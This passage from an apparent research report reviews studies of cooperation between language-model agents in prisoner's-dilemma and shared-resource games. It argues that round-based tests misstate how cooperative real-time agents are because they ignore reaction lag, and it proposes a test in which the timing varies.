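In most tests of cooperation between language models, the models play in rounds, and nothing changes in the game while they compute. Whether the results apply to agents like the two at the database depends partly on how long a round is compared with a real agent's reaction lag.

### Current tests and their results

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most games lasted ten rounds, a number given in the prompt, and each model chose without seeing the other player's current move. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

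These averages cover ten games, some about shared resources. Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit for tat and always defecting, while the other 16 also played each other. A model that retaliates will often defect against such a mix of opponents, so Claude's average understates how often it cooperates with a cooperative partner. Claude cooperated 93 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection.

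Even models that cooperated readily at first differed sharply in the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. The table gives the percentage that cooperated:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only GPT-5 Nano played roughly as backward induction predicts. Gemini 3 Pro took the end of the game into account only once it arrived. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction.

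*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas with simultaneous moves. When the models played each game once, they achieved 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. When each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, they achieved 59 percent. That figure rose to 99 percent after a simulation in which users kept switching to more successful models.

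Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma in which the game had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, with a maximum of 30 rounds. They told the models this chance. OpenAI's models cooperated widely, even when this badly hurt their results, while Google's exploited cooperative opponents.

Other tests use a shared resource. In the fishing scenario of *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose privately how much to catch, the simulation carries out all the catches at once, and the agents then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. Across this and two similar scenarios, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs.

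In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran the fishery simulation with eight newer models. In the standard version, 72.5 percent of runs lasted all 12 rounds, but only 52.5 percent did so without any agent starving. Agents could not starve in the original simulation, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, which is closer to everyday interaction. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike or negotiated an alliance, all in writing. A "game master" worked out the result of each attempted action. The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best), and did worse in scenarios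 that called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour. They all ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write either selfish strategies or ones that served the group, as computer programs, before play began. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of up to 256. In a further simulation, users chose a model and whether to give it selfish or group-minded instructions, and they tended to copy the choices of users who earned more. When the groups were large, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did poorly.

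### What playing in rounds leaves out

In all the tests with simultaneous moves, a response to a defection takes effect exactly one round later. This lag is the same for every player, and no game time passes while a model thinks.

The number of rounds therefore sets the reaction lag, though few testers describe it that way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 rounds, so its lag is a tenth as long, relative to the game, as Affonso's:

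| Test | Rounds | Lag as a share of the game |
|---|---|---|
| *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* | 100 | 1% |
| Willis and colleagues | 20 | 5% |
| Piatti and colleagues; Rehm | Up to 12 | 8% |
| Affonso | 10 | 10% |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 5 on average | 20% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Random, up to 30 | About 10%, 25% or 75% |

A long round can make a defection much more damaging. In Piatti and colleagues' lake, five agents can catch 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If four of them do this and the fifth takes 60 tons, no fish are left, and the others find out too late to stop it. If they could watch the catch day by day, they would have time to object.

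Round-based tests give every player the same lag, which hides differences in speed. In Affonso's tests, the 16 smaller models played each other in every combination, and a model that reasons at length before each move had the same lag as one that answers immediately. In continuous time, the slower model would be easier to exploit.

Tests that don't count thinking time favour models that reason more. In one version of Rehm's fishery, the lake can no longer feed all five agents, but they can pass laws, including ones that expel members. Extended reasoning raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, but the fish stock stayed fixed while the agents reasoned. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, reasoning made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 0.63 with it and 0.65 without. With a running clock, the version without reasoning would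 probably do better because it could respond sooner.

### Which model of time each test resembles

The theory distinguishes discrete, perfectly continuous and inertial continuous time. The tests' designers do not describe them in these terms, so the kind of time each test uses is inferred here from its rules.

Games played in simultaneous rounds are discrete-time games. Taking turns with the clock stopped can resemble perfectly continuous time, but only if nobody earns anything between a move and the reply. Calford and Oprea did this by freezing the clock after the first entry. Haggling usually meets the condition too, because an offer earns nothing until the other side accepts it. If the players are paid after every turn, a defector profits until the other player's turn comes, and the game is better described as discrete time with asynchronous moves.

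Deployed agents usually act in inertial continuous time, meaning that they can act when they are ready but need time to notice what others do and respond. Some do play in rounds, such as those that set petrol prices once a day under Western Australia's rules. Nishimoto and colleagues' experiment falls between the two, because it simulates a lag but has both agents choose simultaneously once a second.

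### The argument that these tests mislead

The argument that round-based tests give a poor picture of deployed agents rests on four premises:

1. Deployed agents react within a small part of their interaction.
2. They can see each other's actions and reverse their own.
3. Their behaviour depends on the reaction lag.
4. The lag in the test differs from the lag in deployment.

If all four hold and the test's rounds are long compared with the real lag, the test will show less cooperation than the agents would achieve in use.

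Willis and colleagues describe a case that seems to fit the premise about fast reactions. Many AI assistants share a service that slows down when they make too many requests, and they act too quickly for their users to approve each decision. But agents must also react quickly relative to the length of their interaction. A lag of 20 seconds is 0.6 percent of an hour but a third of a minute, so agents that meet only for a brief transaction may have no time to respond. Other tasks have real deadlines, such as a sealed-bid auction, which a round-based test represents better than a running clock would because every bidder commits before seeing the other bids, however fast it is.

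The premise that agents can see what others do fits Willis and colleagues' example less well, because the assistants are anonymous and each learns only how many of the others cooperated in the previous round. When evidence is indirect or noisy, faster reactions can make cooperation harder. Agents also cannot always undo their actions. For example, an empty lake does not refill. A round-based test may still mislead in these cases, but there is no general reason to expect it to understate cooperation.

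The most doubtful premise is that behaviour depends on the lag. Language models may have learned to cooperate with cooperative partners, and may do so whatever the timing. Claude Opus's behaviour in the last round is consistent with this, as is Tewolde and colleagues' finding that repeated play differed little whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90 percent.

But that finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. All three values they tested are above this, so a model that understood the theory perfectly could cooperate equally often in all three. Payne and Alloui-Cros went below the threshold, which is also 50 percent with their payoffs, by giving the game only a 25 percent chance of continuing. They report that the models reasoned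 about how long the game might last and played differently as its likely length changed, Google's more so than OpenAI's. Cooperation also changed with the delay in Nishimoto and colleagues' experiment, though not in the way the theory predicts.

Some models probably respond to timing much more than others, and a new version may not behave like the old one. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 to 57 percent over four generations of Google's Flash models. The models in all these studies are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

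A model's results depend on timing even if its behaviour doesn't. Suppose model B cooperates until it notices a defection. A round-based test may predict B's choices correctly, but in real time a rival can exploit B for 2 seconds or 200, depending on how fast B reacts.

A tester can partly address the last premise by choosing the right number of rounds. Agents with a 20-second lag that share a server for an hour have the same relative lag as players in a 180-round game. Such a game may be a good substitute for continuous play, since Friedman and Oprea's subjects cooperated nearly as much in one-second rounds as in continuous time. But the right number of rounds depends on the model and its settings. With the lags estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra, an hour corresponds to about 212 rounds at low reasoning effort and 17 at maximum effort. If two agents have different lags, no single number of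 rounds is right for both.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues that evaluations should specify the environment in which models interact instead of treating cooperation as a stable property of a model. Such a specification is incomplete without the reaction lag, even if it gives the payoffs and the number of players.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose the two database agents will share the server for exactly an hour, have a lag of 20 seconds and behave like Friedman and Oprea's subjects. The formula for games with a known end predicts that the median pair will cooperate for 98 percent of the hour. Their developer tests them in a ten-round game with the same payoffs. The lag is then one round, a tenth of the game, so the formula predicts only 65 percent. The developer might conclude that the agents will fail to cooperate for about a third of the hour and impose an unnecessary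 limit on their queries.

The ten-round test would also exaggerate the effect of the payoffs. If mutual defection were worth 2 points instead of 1, predicted cooperation would fall to 29 percent in the test but only to 96 percent in the hour. The ten-round format would reduce cooperation less for a model that defects only at the very end, as Gemini 3 Pro tended to, but such a model would still defect for 10 percent of the test, compared with less than 1 percent of the hour.

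A ten-round test can also overestimate cooperation. If the agents shared the server for only a minute, a 20-second lag would take up a third of the game. The formula would then predict no cooperation, although the test would still suggest 65 percent.

Suppose two shops' agents each decide when to start a flash sale within a ten-minute period, with the payoffs from Calford and Oprea's entry game. The developer's software stops the clock when one agent starts its sale, so the other can respond at the same moment. If the agents behave like Calford and Oprea's subjects, they wait until about minute four and earn 36 points each.

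In actual use, the clock keeps running during the 20 seconds each agent takes to respond. Agents that follow minimax regret then start within the first 20 seconds and earn only 20 to 23 points each, as calculated earlier. By stopping the clock, the test removed the lag that makes starting first worthwhile.

### A test that varies the timing

A better test could use the database game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points per second and a clock that keeps running while the models compute. A language model agent has already done something similar in *Time to Talk* (2025), where it played the party game Mafia with people and had to decide when to speak as well as what to say.

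The tester would measure how long each agent takes to notice a change and respond, then add delay to reach a chosen total lag. The game clock could advance by a fixed amount for every token the model writes, as in one version of *Realtime-Bench*, so that server load does not affect the results. Each agent would know both lags and whether the game has a fixed end. It would also see the full history, so that it could connect a late response with the defection that caused it. Neutral names for the two actions, like the random letters Affonso used, would make the game harder to recognise.

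Each model would first play against a simple program that follows grim trigger with a fixed lag. This would show whether the model exploits a slow opponent, without the chains of retaliation that can arise between two models. Models would then play each other. With about 100 games per condition, the test would usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points in the share of pairs still cooperating halfway through.

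The first comparison varies the lag and the ending together. Half the games last exactly ten minutes, and the rest end at random after ten minutes on average. The middle column gives the prediction of Friedman and Oprea's formula, and the last column shows whether grim trigger can sustain cooperation:

| Lag, both agents | Known end: time spent cooperating | Random end: can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|
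| 20 seconds | 88% | Yes |
| 1 minute | 65% | Yes |
| 2 minutes | 29% | Yes |
| 5 minutes | 0% | Yes |
| 9 minutes | 0% | No |

Announcing the end should therefore matter little with a 20-second lag and a great deal with a five-minute lag. Agents that use full backward induction would defect throughout every game with a known end. A model that follows a learned norm would make much the same choices in every row.

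To test the effect of unequal speed, the tester would give agent A a lag of 20 seconds and agent B a lag of nine minutes in games that end at a random time. A should be the first to defect, and cooperation should be about as rare as when both agents have a nine-minute lag. Shortening A's lag further should not increase cooperation, but cutting B's lag to five minutes should, because A would then expect to lose by defecting.

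The last comparison changes what the agents can observe but keeps the rates of time-outs and completed jobs from the earlier examples. The agents can earn up to 3 points a second if the server publishes both query rates, and about 2 if it reports only time-outs and they react fast.

If the server reports only completed maintenance jobs, slower play should help. Agents that must keep each action for 20 seconds can do no better than mutual defection. Agents that must keep each action for a minute, and see the reports only after that minute, can earn up to 2.69 points. Evdokimov and Rahman's human subjects did not benefit from getting information in batches, so language models may not either.

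Each model should also play a round-based version with the same payoffs and relative lag. A ten-minute game with a one-minute lag would have ten rounds. If a model cooperates equally often in both versions, developers can test it with the cheaper round-based version when both agents have the same lag.
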